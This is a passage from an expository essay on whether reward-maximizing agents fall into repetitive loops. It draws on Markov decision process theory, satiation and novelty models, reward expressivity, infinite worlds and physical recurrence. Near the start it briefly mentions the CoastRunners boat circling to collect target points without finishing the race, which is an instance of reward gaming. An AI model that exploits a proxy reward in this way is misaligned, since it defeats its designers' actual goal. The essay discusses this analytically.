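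Potential-based bonuses can still help the agent learn faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they have the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good its options are. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that can change which policy is best.

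The theorem also can't remove a loop that was best to begin with. DeepMind describes the points for targets in CoastRunners as a badly designed bonus, which they were if the aim was to finish the race. If the aim was to score points, the boat was playing well. So whether its circling was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. Premise 6 likewise needs a standard of value from outside the sum of rewards.

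### What training adds

The theorems about stationary policies concern the best policy, but training may produce a different one. Training can even produce repetition that maximizing reward doesn't require.

Suppose a program can press either of two buttons, and both always give the same reward. Any mix of the two is optimal. The program starts by choosing each with probability 1/2. After each press, it raises the probability of the button it pressed by a tenth of the distance to 1. This rule favours neither button on average, because the program presses the likelier button more often but raises its probability by less each time.

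In any single run, though, the program is almost certain to end up repeating one button, and which one depends on luck. The chance that two presses made with the current probabilities would differ starts at 1/2, and on average it shrinks by 1% per round, to about 0.18 after 100 rounds and 0.003 after 500.

Training of this kind can also settle on the worse option. If the left button gives a slightly larger reward, so that pressing it moves the probabilities by 10% of the remaining distance, compared with 9% for the right button, about a quarter of runs still end with the program always pressing the right button. The gambler abandoned a good machine after calculating that further trials weren't worth their cost, whereas this program repeats the worse choice only because it happened to make that choice often early on.

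Practical training methods are more elaborate, and some reward variety directly to prevent this kind of collapse. But the two explanations for repetition can be hard to tell apart in a trained system. Suppose a language model learns from people's scores for its jokes and ends up telling only one. That joke may score slightly higher than all the others, in which case telling it every time maximizes the score. Or many jokes may score equally well, in which case the repetition comes from the training process. Training the model again with different random choices would help to distinguish the cases, since a real difference in scores should usually lead to the same joke. The test is imperfect because a model that already favours one joke may keep returning to it even if the scores are tied. Under the two-button rule, a program that starts out pressing one button 90% of the time ends up pressing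 only that button in 90% of runs.

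## Pleasures that wear off and rewards for novelty

Under Premise 1, a state gives the same reward on every visit. But most people's pleasures wear off, and an agent whose pleasures do would seem to have good reason to keep changing what it does.

Suppose a diner eats one of three dishes every evening. Dishes A and B are each worth 10 if the diner hasn't eaten them in the last two days and 4 otherwise, while C is always worth 8. As with the slot machines, the kitchen alone has only one state, so a deterministic stationary policy based on it means eating the same dish forever. The best such policy is to always eat C, for 8 a day. Choosing at random each evening, regardless of earlier choices, raises the average to only 8.17 at best. That mix has A and B about 9% of the time each and C on the other evenings.

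A diner who remembers can do better by rotating A, B and C, which gives 10, 10 and 8, an average of 9.33 an evening. No plan has a higher average, because any three evenings in a row include at most one A worth 10 and one B worth 10, so the three evenings total at most 28.

### Adding the past to the state

Just as the gambler's state included beliefs, the diner's state can include the last two dishes, which gives nine enlarged states. The best plan is then a stationary policy, because it depends only on the current enlarged state: after A and B eat C, after B and C eat A, and after C and A eat B. The proofs of premises 3 and 4 don't depend on what a state contains, so they still apply, and the diner ends in a cycle of period 3. Because of satiation, the diner repeats a sequence of three dishes instead of a single dish.

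The record can leave out anything that doesn't affect later rewards. A diner who has eaten A twice and one who has eaten C and then A are in the same position, since both had A yesterday and neither has had B lately. Merging such cases leaves seven enlarged states. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general construction, in which two histories that end in the same state count as one enlarged state if the agent would rank all its future plans the same way after either.

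Premise 4 holds if this leaves finitely many enlarged states, but a longer memory allows longer loops. A diner who needed a year's rest from each dish to enjoy it at its best would have to rotate through 366 dishes.

### Songs that recover

Researchers who design recommendation systems have studied this problem, because people tire of songs and products they encounter too often. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) models it with slot machines whose average payouts depend on how long ago the gambler last played them.

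Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let satiation build up gradually. Each play of a song adds to the listener's satiation with it, and the accumulated satiation shrinks by a fixed factor every day. Suppose every song is worth 10 when fresh, yesterday's play takes 2 off its value, a play the day before takes off 1, and so on, halving each day. A listener who rotates a fixed set of songs eventually gets the following:

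| Songs in the rotation | Average per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 8.67 |
| 3 | 9.43 |
| 5 | 9.87 |
| 10 | 9.996 |

Satiation here can take any value in a range, so the pigeonhole argument doesn't apply. But Leqi and colleagues prove that if all the songs share the same values and dynamics, rotating through all of them is best over any number of days. Each pair of plays of the same song reduces the listener's total enjoyment, but the reduction is smaller the further apart the plays are, and rotation keeps them as far apart as possible.

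The table also shows that an agent whose pleasures recover quickly could repeat a small set of them forever. With ten songs, the listener loses only 0.004 a day to satiation, so the listener would never gain by playing an eleventh song worth 9.9 when fresh.

The best plan is harder to find when the options differ, because choosing the best option each day, as the diner could have done, doesn't always work. Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2021), in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, give an example in which one option is worth 1 after a rest and only a little on consecutive days, while another is always worth nothing. If "a little" is 0.1, an agent that always takes the better option gets 0.1 a day after the first day. The best plan is to alternate between the two options, which gives an average of 0.5 a day.

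In their model, the value of an option depends on how many days in a row the agent has just chosen it, or on how long the agent has left it alone. With two options, every deterministic policy that depends only on this information ends in a cycle. If the agent eventually stops switching, it repeats one option forever. If it keeps switching, then after each switch from A to B it has chosen B for one day and last chose A the day before. Its state is the same every time, so the same choices follow.

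With three options, the agent can leave one unused for any length of time while it switches between the others, so there are infinitely many states. Laforgue and colleagues found best policies that never settle into a cycle, but left open whether some cyclic policy is always equally good. Exact ties are enough to produce best policies that never settle into a cycle, as they were in the Garden world.

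The agent can't gain much by avoiding cycles. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are K options, and an option played on consecutive days is worth the same each day after the first. Some stretch of d days in a best plan must have an average reward at least as high as the whole plan's. If the agent repeats that stretch forever, only the first play of each option in each round can be worth less than it was in the original plan, and by at most 1. The agent then loses at most K/d a day, or 0.01 for three options and a 300-day cycle.

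Even finding the best cycle is NP-hard in this model, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it, but simple schedules can still do well. In *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) consider a live-stream host who promotes 50 of 500 products in each session. They schedule each chosen product at its own fixed interval, and prove that the share of the best possible total this earns approaches 1 as the number of products per session grows.

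Some pleasures never recover. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) studies options whose value can only fall with each use, and proves that taking the most valuable option each time is best. Suppose a novel is worth 12 on the first reading, 6 on the second, 4 on the third, 3 on the fourth and 2.4 on the fifth, while a walk is always worth 2.5. The agent reads the novel four times and then walks every day forever, because its boredom with the novel is permanent and the walk doesn't wear off.

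### Habits that reward repetition

Past consumption can also make repetition more attractive. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) combines satiation with *habituation*, in which people get used to a level of consumption and judge what they have against it, so someone used to a daily concert suffers on a day without one.

In one of their examples, a person chooses among three equally good activities. Satiation stays the same, but the speed at which habits form varies. If a habit moves at most 1% of the way towards current consumption in each period, the best plan is to rotate all three activities. At 5%, it is to alternate between any two. At 10% or more, it is to repeat one forever, because starting the others would only create habits that the person would then have to leave unsatisfied.

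Another example has an activity A that creates both satiation and a habit, and a less enjoyable activity B that creates neither. Over ten periods the best sequence is A, B, A, B, A, B, A, A, A, A. The final run of As is partly a last-step effect, since a break from A is useless when no later period will benefit. With satiation alone, the last B comes in the eighth period, so the best sequence ends in two As. Adding the habit moves the last B to the sixth period, which fits Baucells and Sarin's observation that young people seek variety and older people tend to settle into a few habits.

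Economists have used similar models to explain binges. Dockner and Feichtinger (1991), in *Cyclical Consumption Patterns and Rational Addiction*, extend work by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy on consumers who plan their addictions by maximizing discounted utility. If each good builds up only one stock of past consumption, the best path rises or falls steadily and may settle, but it never cycles. A cycle requires one good that adds to two stocks with opposite effects. Eating, for example, increases both appetite, which encourages more eating, and body weight, which makes eating less attractive. If the appetite fades faster than the weight, the consumer can alternate between feasting and dieting.

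Their numerical example has a cycle that continues forever, but its consumer is extremely impatient. The time preference rate is about 5.8, so utility one unit of time later counts for about 0.3% as much as utility now, while the appetite takes 1.5 units of time to fade by half. Like the irregular paths in the planned economy, this example is weak evidence about what a patient agent would do. Impatience may matter in a different way if the consumer can borrow and save. Wirl and Feichtinger (1995) prove in *Persistent Cyclical Consumption* that a gap between a person's own discount rate and the market rate of interest can also make cycles rational.

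### A bonus for spreading time evenly

In all these models, variety is a means of avoiding satiation. We could instead reward the agent for variety itself. One way is to pay it for spreading its time evenly over the states. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, the *entropy* of these shares is

−Σ d(s) log d(s).

Entropy is zero if the agent spends all its time in one state, and reaches its maximum, log N, if the agent divides its time equally among all N states. In *maximum-entropy exploration*, designers train an agent to maximize entropy so that it learns about the whole world before they give it a task.

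In the Garden world, an agent can maximize this kind of reward for variety by repeating a short loop through Garden, Summit and Valley forever. It visits every state equally often, and an observer who has seen three days can predict all the others.

Some worlds have no such tour. On the island, the traveller has to pass through town to get from the beach to the hut. A deterministic stationary policy always makes the same choice in town, so its cycle contains at most two places and its entropy is at most log 2, or 0.69. The maximum is log 3, or 1.10. A traveller can achieve it with a random policy that chooses each of the three places with probability 1/3 when in town and returns to town with probability 1/3 when anywhere else. A traveller who remembers the past can also achieve it by repeating the sequence town, beach, beach, town, hut, hut.

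This is an exception to premise 3 as we have used it so far. No deterministic stationary policy is best, because entropy isn't a sum of rewards on states. An average reward is linear in the shares of time spent in each state, so an agent that maximizes it gains nothing by mixing. Entropy is strictly concave in those shares, so mixing can be strictly better, as smoothing was for the planner.

The agent still doesn't need to remember the past to get the right shares. For any policy, there is a randomized stationary policy that chooses each action in a given state as often, overall, as the original policy does there. The two policies' discounted shares match exactly. For long-run shares, a randomized stationary policy can come as close as we like if every state is reachable from every other. For example, a traveller who makes each stay longer than the last can spend half the time at the beach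 and half at the hut, with a vanishing share in town. A stationary policy can only approximate this, by leaving the beach and the hut very rarely.

An agent may also want to balance variety against ordinary rewards. Suppose a diner can choose freely among three dishes that are always worth 10, 8 and 6, and maximizes the average reward plus twice the entropy of the shares of days spent on each dish. The best shares are proportional to e⁵, e⁴ and e³, or about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. A cycle of 200 days with 133, 49 and 18 servings matches these percentages. The diner could eat the first dish 133 days in a row, because the shares don't depend on the order.

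Memory matters over a short run. A traveller who chooses at random among three places each day has only a 2 in 9 chance of seeing all three in three days, while one who remembers where they have been can always do it.

### A bonus for first visits

Another possibility is to pay the agent the first time it enters each state. In the Garden world, suppose γ is 0.9, the agent has only ever been in the Garden, and its first visits to the Summit and the Valley each earn a bonus b. Staying is worth 60. Making one trip and then staying in the Garden is worth

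6 + 0.9(10 + b) + 0.81(1 + b) + 0.729 × 60 = 59.55 + 1.71b.

So if b is above about 0.26, the agent makes one trip out of the Garden immediately and never leaves again, and if b is lower, it never leaves at all. An agent that maximizes its long-run average can ignore the bonus, because a finite bonus doesn't change that average.

More realistic versions give a smaller reward for a new place that resembles places already visited. If the agent can see most of the Valley from the Summit, a first visit to the Valley might be worth 2 before the agent has climbed the Summit and 1 afterwards. A reward for a set of visited places is *submodular* if adding a new place to the set never raises the reward by more than adding it to a subset would. The best route is harder to plan when the value of each place depends on which others the agent has visited.

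Such a bonus must also run out in a finite world. The enlarged state combines the current state with the set of states already visited, and the Garden world has 12 such combinations. The set of visited states can only grow, so it eventually stops changing. From then on, the rewards are fixed as in an ordinary world, and some best policy ends in a loop.

Although the bonus for new patterns eventually runs out, an agent with the panel of 300 lights could keep collecting it for an astronomical number of steps. But most of these patterns would look much the same to a person, and the bonus would run out much sooner if it treated similar patterns as one.

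### A bonus that never runs out

Novelty can last only if the agent's history can grow without end. Otherwise there are finitely many enlarged states, some best policy loops through them, and the record is the same in the millionth round as in the second.

The world can still be tiny. Suppose an agent writes a 0 or a 1 every day and earns a reward of 1 unless its latest digits form three copies of the same block in a row, such as 000 or 010101, in which case it earns nothing that day. Any path that ends in a cycle eventually stops earning rewards, because from the end of the cycle's third round onwards, every new digit completes a third consecutive copy of some block.

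The agent can still earn 1 every day by writing the Morse sequence, 01101001…, an earlier example of a path that never repeats. Axel Thue proved that no block appears three times in a row in this sequence. So the agent has a best plan that never ends in a loop, even though it writes only two digits.

The result depends on the bonus covering blocks of every length. If it covered only blocks of up to 100 digits, a record of the last 299 digits would be enough to calculate each day's reward. The enlarged world would then be finite, and some best policy would eventually repeat a loop of more than 100 days.

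### What rewards on states cannot express

A reward that depends only on the two digits could not replace this bonus. Under any such reward, some best plan ends in a loop, so endless novelty can be as good as repetition but not better.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied such limits more generally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider a designer who conveys a task to a learning agent through rewards that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of finite paths. They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no such reward can convey. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and world, or establish that none exists.

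One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and the designer accepts three of the four possible policies. Suppose a cook serves fish or meat at lunch and at dinner, and only fish at both meals is unacceptable. If the three acceptable menus must be equally good, fish must be worth the same as meat at each meal, which makes fish at both meals just as good. The designer can avoid this by letting the acceptable menus differ in value. If meat is worth 1 and fish 0, with no discounting, the three acceptable menus are worth 2, 1 and 1, and fish at both meals is worth 0.

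A simple taste for variety has no such solution. Suppose the two acceptable menus are those that serve something different at each meal. The value of a menu is the value of its lunch plus that of its dinner, so

(fish, meat) + (meat, fish) = (fish, fish) + (meat, meat).

The two varied menus can't both be worth more than both of the menus that repeat a dish. If the state at dinner also includes what the cook served at lunch, the problem disappears, because fish after meat can then have a different reward from fish after fish.

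Abel and colleagues prove that Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks, but not which tasks these are. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when such rewards can express tasks of three classes: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Maximizing the smaller of two totals, such as time at the beach and time at the hut, is a task with several objectives. This task requires variety, but under any single reward on the island's three places, the agent could do just as well with a plan that neglects the beach or the hut.

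These limits mostly concern how plans compare with each other. If we only want one particular deterministic stationary policy to be best, we can always choose rewards that make it so. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that we can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other.

### Which preferences lead to a sum

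Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also ask which preferences over histories make value a sum of rewards. They start by applying John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility to whole paths through a world. These axioms alone allow the past to affect every choice.

They then add *memorylessness*: when the agent compares possible futures from a given state, its ranking doesn't depend on how it got there. This isn't enough for a sum. The value of a path becomes

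reward of the first move + m × value of the rest,

where the multiplier m is positive and may differ from move to move. Suppose a heavy breakfast is worth 5 but halves the value of everything later, while a light one is worth 3 and has no such effect. In the afternoon, a concert is worth 10 and a film 8. The concert is the better choice after either breakfast, and the heavy breakfast is better by itself. But the heavy breakfast with the concert is worth 5 + 5 = 10, and the light breakfast with the film is worth 3 + 8 = 11.

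A stronger axiom, *additivity*, excludes such cases. It requires that a change in the past leave the ranking unchanged even when each future is only one possible outcome of a gamble. All the multipliers then equal 1, and value is a plain sum. Discounting fits this scheme if 1 − γ is the chance that the world ends after each step. If the agent cares only about where a path starts and ends, the path's value is the difference between the potentials of those two states, as with the shaping bonuses, so every loop is worth zero.

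Premise 3 requires only memorylessness, which means that the past doesn't change how the agent ranks its futures. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if every policy has a well-defined value, some best policy depends only on the current state, whatever the multipliers are. So rejecting the sum in premise 1 isn't enough to rule out a stationary best policy. The agent must violate memorylessness, as the diner does, and even then adding the past to the state makes a best policy stationary again.

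Pitis reaches a similar conclusion from seven axioms, with a short proof that uses no sum. If an agent follows the first-day rule of any best policy for one day and then starts the whole policy afresh on the second, this is still best, because the policy was best from every state the agent might wake up in. By the same reasoning, it is also best to use the first-day rule for any number of days before starting the policy. One of the axioms is that changes in the very distant future make a vanishing difference, so the stationary policy of using the first-day rule forever is also best.

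In Pitis's theory, the discount factor can vary with the state and the action, and can even exceed 1 for a while if there is discounting in the long run. To show that this matters, Pitis imagines an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. If the discount factor is fixed, some reasonable-looking values for the agent's options don't fit any choice of rewards for the three paths. A reward function with a fixed discount factor can always reproduce the best policy and its value, but it may rank worse policies in the wrong order.

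Varying discount factors can also change which state an agent prefers to hold. Suppose one state gives a reward of 10 a day and multiplies the value of everything later by 0.5, while another gives 6 a day and multiplies it by 0.9. Holding the first forever is worth 20 and holding the second forever is worth 60, so an agent that can hold either chooses the second, despite its lower daily reward.

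## Worlds without a best state, and worlds that must repeat

In a finite world, some state has the highest reward, and a path must eventually revisit a state. An infinite world may have no best state, because a slightly better state may always lie further on.

### A staircase with no top

A staircase has infinitely many steps, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each day on step n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, so the daily reward is 0 on step 1, 0.5 on step 2 and 0.9 on step 10. An agent on any step can stay there or climb to the next one, but each climb includes a day on a landing, where the reward is 0.

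A stationary policy either stops on some step or never stops. If it stops on step n, its long-run average is 1 − 1/n. If it never stops, the agent spends every other day on a landing, and the average is 1/2. No stationary policy reaches an average of 1, but stopping on a high enough step brings the average as close to 1 as we like.

An agent that remembers how long it has rested can achieve a long-run average of 1 by resting n days on step n and then climbing. By the time it has crossed the landing above step n, it has collected a total reward of n(n − 1)/2 in n(n + 3)/2 days, an average of (n − 1)/(n + 3). The average is 0.69 after ten steps, 0.96 after a hundred and 0.996 after a thousand. No policy can average more than 1, so this plan is optimal, even though the agent never stays on one step for good.

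*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses this example, which comes from a textbook by Martin Puterman. In the paper's version, the reward depends on the action, and an agent that climbs forever gets no reward.

The plan becomes stationary if the state includes the number of days the agent has spent on its current step. A randomized policy doesn't need that record. If the agent on step n climbs with probability 1/n each day, it stays there for n days on average, and its long-run average reward is 1 with probability 1.

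This future never repeats, but it isn't very varied either. From step 36,525 on, every stay lasts at least a century.

A discounting agent does stop. If it stays on step n for good, it gets 1 − 1/n a day from tomorrow. If it climbs once, it gets nothing tomorrow and 1 − 1/(n + 1) a day after that. Climbing is better if

γ(1 − 1/(n + 1)) > 1 − 1/n, which simplifies to γ > 1 − 1/n².

This condition gets harder to meet with every step, so once climbing one more step isn't worthwhile, climbing further isn't either. With γ = 0.9 the agent stops on step 4, with γ = 0.999 on step 32, and with γ = 0.99999 on step 317.

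Premise 3 therefore still holds under discounting. The proof from Bellman's equation works in any infinite world where rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions. But on the staircase a more patient agent always climbs higher, so there is no Blackwell discount factor above which the best policy stops changing, and no discounting agent reaches the best long-run average.

### Prizes that improve with waiting

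In some worlds no policy is optimal. Suppose an endless corridor has a door at every position. Behind door n is a room with no way out, where each day is worth 1 − 1/n. A day in the corridor is worth 0. An agent that enters room n has a long-run average of 1 − 1/n, but it would have done better in the next room. An agent that passes every door for that reason averages 0, the lowest possible average. Memory doesn't help, because the agent can enter only one room.

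A stationary policy can still do nearly as well as anything else here, for example by entering the first room after door 1,000. Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, proved a general result of this kind for worlds with countably many states, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the agent adds up its rewards without discounting, no reward is negative, and the most it can expect from any state is finite, then for every ε above 0, some stationary policy has an expected total of at least 1 − ε times the best possible from every starting state.

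One special case is a world where the agent wants to maximize its chance of ever reaching a goal. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, explain that such a world may have no optimal policy, but if it has one, some stationary policy is also optimal. They also show that this depends on the agent acting alone. In one of their games, the player can be sure of reaching the goal from every state, whatever the opponent does. But if the player's strategy uses only a clock and a finite memory, an opponent with infinitely many moves to choose from can make the chance of success as small as it likes.

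Ornstein's guarantee concerns a share of the total, and an example by Blackwell shows why. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, goes through it. In simplified form, a gambler has a pot of 2ⁿ − 1 coins and can take it, at one coin a day, or toss a coin. Heads raises n by one, and tails loses everything. A gambler who tosses k times before taking the pot expects

(2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ = 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ.

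Every further toss raises this slightly, but a gambler who always tosses ends up with nothing. A gambler who tosses ten times and then takes the pot comes within a thousandth of a coin of the limit from every starting pot, but has to count the tosses.

A stationary policy fixes in advance which pots the gambler takes. A gambler who starts with one of those pots gets 2ⁿ − 1, one coin below the limit. If the policy never takes pots above a certain size, a gambler who starts above that size gets nothing. So no stationary policy comes within half a coin of the limit from every start. But one coin is a tiny share of a large pot, so the rule "take any pot of at least 1,023 coins" loses less than 0.1% from every start.

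Even this kind of guarantee can fail when a world has uncountably many states. Ornstein constructed such a world, in which the agent can make its chance of reaching the goal as close to 1 as it likes from any state, but every stationary policy has some starting state from which that chance is less than 1/2.

Long-run averages are harder still. Yu (2021) notes in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* that even with countably many states, there may be no stationary policy that is nearly optimal. Mayr and Munday (2022) study in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* an agent that wants the best chance of keeping its rewards, or their running average or total, from staying below zero in the long run. Some of these aims require no memory, while others require a clock, a record of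 the agent's total reward, or both.

### When an infinite world behaves like a finite one

Xia and colleagues give a condition under which some stationary policy has the best long-run average. Each state must have finitely many actions, and two policies that agree on the first k states must have nearly the same average when k is large. The staircase fails the second requirement, because "stop on step 1,000" and "never stop" agree on the first 999 steps but have averages of 0.999 and 0.5.

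Queues often pass this test. If the staff at a counter can serve customers faster than new ones arrive, very long queues are rare, so the manager's plan for a queue of a million people hardly affects the average.

Some infinite worlds are equivalent to finite ones for this purpose. Suppose all but finitely many states are worse, by a fixed margin, than an average the agent can get. Any good stationary policy must then keep returning to the finite set of better states. Leizarowitz and Shwartz (2007), in *Exact finite approximations of average-cost countable Markov Decision Processes*, show how to replace such a world with a finite one that has twice as many states as that set and the same best average. Their method does not apply to "drifting" worlds, where every nearly optimal stationary policy eventually leaves any finite set of states for good.

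So an infinite number of states isn't enough to prevent repetition. The agent also needs a reason to keep going further out.

### An economy that never stops improving

Better technology could be such a reason. The staircase describes an economy like this if each step is a level of technology and each landing is a period spent on research. Technology can improve forever, but utility has a ceiling of 1. A planner who discounts stops research at some level and stays there, even though better technology is always available. A planner who maximizes the long-run average never stops, but spends a shrinking share of time on research.

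The result changes if the gains don't shrink. Suppose a year of research costs 10% of that year's output and raises all later output by 2%, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. The research costs about 0.105 in utility this year and adds about 0.020 in every later year, whatever the level of output. It is worthwhile if

0.020 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.105,

which holds when γ is above about 0.84. A planner more patient than that does research every year forever. This is a stationary policy that never returns to a state, so premise 3 holds and premise 4 fails. A less patient planner never does any research, and output stays the same forever.

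The long-run average is no use for ranking plans in this economy, because average utility grows without limit whether research happens every year or every tenth year.

Discounting can also fail to guarantee an optimal policy if rewards grow too fast. Suppose the value of a forest's timber grows by 2% a year, and an owner with γ = 0.99 can fell it once. Each year of waiting multiplies the discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, so there is no best year to fell the forest. An owner who always waits gets nothing, like the agent in the corridor.

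However, unlimited growth requires infinitely many states, because each new level of technology must differ physically from all earlier ones. If the world has finitely many states, growth must eventually stop or reverse.

### A closed world repeats whatever anyone wants

An agent with a history-dependent policy must store its record of the past somewhere in the world, such as a brain, a notebook or a computer. If the world is closed, finite and deterministic, its complete state, including the agent and its memory, determines the next complete state. By the pigeonhole principle, some complete state must eventually recur, and from then on the whole world repeats the same cycle.

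This is much stronger than premise 4, which applies only to stationary policies. It holds whatever the agent values and whether or not it maximizes anything, so even an agent that hates repetition will repeat itself.

The agent that avoided repetition by writing the Morse sequence can work out each digit from the day's number, counting from 0. It writes the number in binary and counts the 1s, and the digit is 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. This requires a counter for the days. A 100-bit counter has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, distinct configurations. After that many days, it returns to zero and the agent starts the same sequence again.

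Even at a billion digits a second, this would take 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe, and each additional bit would double the time.

In a finite world with chance, the path need not become periodic, but at least one complete state must still recur infinitely often.

A finite world returns exactly to its starting state if it is also *invertible*, meaning that each state has exactly one predecessor, so the present fixes the past as well as the future. Wallace (2013) gives a short proof in *Recurrence Theorems*. Suppose the world is in the same state after n steps and after m steps, with m larger. Going back n steps from either point leads to the same state, so the starting state is also the state after m − n steps.

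The Garden world isn't invertible, because under the patient agent's policy both the Garden and the Valley lead to the Garden, where the agent then stays. In an invertible world, each complete state has only one predecessor, so a complete state that leads to itself can't be reached from any other.

An invertible world as a whole therefore cannot have the flat future of premise 5 unless it started in the state that repeats. An agent could keep a garden unchanged only by changing something else, for example by warming the air outside. A finite world has limited room for such changes, and it eventually returns to how it was before anyone planted the garden.

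Real physical systems can take a continuous range of states, so we can't expect exact recurrence, but Wallace proves approximate versions. In classical mechanics, if a system has a limited range of positions and speeds available to it, almost every state eventually returns as close as we like to where it began. In quantum mechanics, every state does so if the energy levels are discrete, have a lowest value, and are finite in number below any given energy. A single particle moving away through empty space satisfies neither condition and never returns.

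### How many states are there?

In physics, the *entropy* of a system measures the logarithm of its number of possible microscopic states. An entropy of S, in units of Boltzmann's constant k, corresponds to about eˢ states. Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the entropy of a system of total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives it as

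S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light, and E includes the energy equivalent of the system's mass. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, restricts the claim to complete systems whose own gravity is weak, and defends it against several supposed counterexamples. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out that the bound is violated under one natural choice of definitions for energy and entropy.

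Hayden and Wang (2023) write in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* that Horacio Casini found a precise version of the Bekenstein bound that follows from quantum field theory, but that the general reading of the bound as a limit on information is "folklore rather than established fact". They tested this reading on a model in which a stationary sender signals to an accelerating receiver. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the limit. Zero-bits, a weaker resource useful for tasks such as checking whether two quantum states match, obeyed it only if limits applied to the sender as well as the receiver.

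For the universe as a whole, the main question is how it expands. Its expansion is accelerating, and the simplest explanation is a *cosmological constant*, a fixed energy density of empty space. If that is right, each observer has a *horizon*, a distance beyond which nothing can ever affect them. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) notes that this horizon's entropy can serve as an upper bound on the entropy of the universe.

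*Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) estimates the present entropy of the observable universe at 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ k, most of it in supermassive black holes. As this region expands, one proposed bound on its entropy levels off at around 10¹²³ k, but Bekenstein's bound grows indefinitely, so it sets no fixed limit.

### What would come back

In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind work out what a finite number of states would mean for the far future. They assume that the cosmological constant is permanent, that ordinary quantum mechanics describes everything within an observer's horizon as a closed system, and that this system evolves invertibly. With a maximum entropy of about 10¹²⁰, the universe then returns to something like its early state after a time of order e to the power 10¹²⁰. Switching from seconds to years makes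 no visible difference to a number of that size.

They compare this universe to gas in a sealed box. Gas that starts in one corner spreads out, and may form structures such as eddies on the way. Then little happens for an extremely long time, until the molecules gather in the corner again by chance. So a recurrent universe would be almost empty nearly all the time, and inhabited periods would be rare and arise by chance.

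Most of those periods wouldn't repeat our history either. Dyson and colleagues calculate that far more of the possible accidents produce habitable worlds directly than begin with a new Big Bang. One example is a universe like ours but with background radiation at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7. A typical observer should then find a world with no sensible history, but we don't. They take this as a reason to doubt their assumptions, and suggest that the universe may not have a true cosmological constant.

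Other physicists question the recurrence itself. *The Trouble with de Sitter Space* argues that finite entropy conflicts with the exact symmetry of a space dominated by a cosmological constant. The entropy might be infinite, or such a space might always decay before a recurrence. *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* describes a model in which recurrences happen but never reproduce the history that led to intelligent life. It adds that no machine made of ordinary matter could last long enough to observe a recurrence.

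Any civilization would probably be gone long before then. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy and information in any universe that expands forever, and that it must use energy to erase old memories and make room for new ones. They conclude that conscious life must end, although it could last more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years. Even if computers could run forever without wasting energy, a finite supply of information would allow only finitely many different computations, and any further computing would be an "eternal reshuffling of the same data". Their argument assumes that consciousness is a kind of computation, and that nobody can use exotic gravitational effects to reach other regions or create new universes.

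If they are right, premise 2 fails, because there is a last step. A finite number of states then wouldn't force any civilization to repeat itself, since a 358-bit counter can give every second of 10¹⁰⁰ years a different number. The fear of a flat future remains, though, because the turnpike theorems show that a long finite plan can also spend nearly all its time near one state.

### The length of the loop

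Repetition alone therefore doesn't distinguish a maximizer of state rewards from anyone else. In a closed, finite, deterministic world, a civilization that valued novelty above everything would also end in a loop. The fear applies to maximizers in particular only if their loop is short compared with a life or a civilization.

If each step takes one second, a loop of 2³² states lasts 136 years, longer than any human life, and a loop of 2³⁹ states lasts more than 17,000 years. The general bound on the period allows loops this long. But if the agent can stay in a best state, a short loop is optimal, and evidence from chaotic systems suggests that the best cycles are usually short even when it can't.

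In an invertible world, the fear also has to be limited to the part of the world that determines the reward. That part can stay the same or repeat quickly for a very long time while heat and waste build up elsewhere. If the best level of the aliens' video game takes an hour, they play it about 700,000 times in eighty years, but the complete state of their world never has to repeat in that time.

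## The same perfect day for ever: what is repeated, and whether that is bad

A future can satisfy premises 1 to 5 and repeat itself without anyone having a reason to regret it. Premise 6 is that such a future is bad, and whether that is true is easier to judge in a detailed case.

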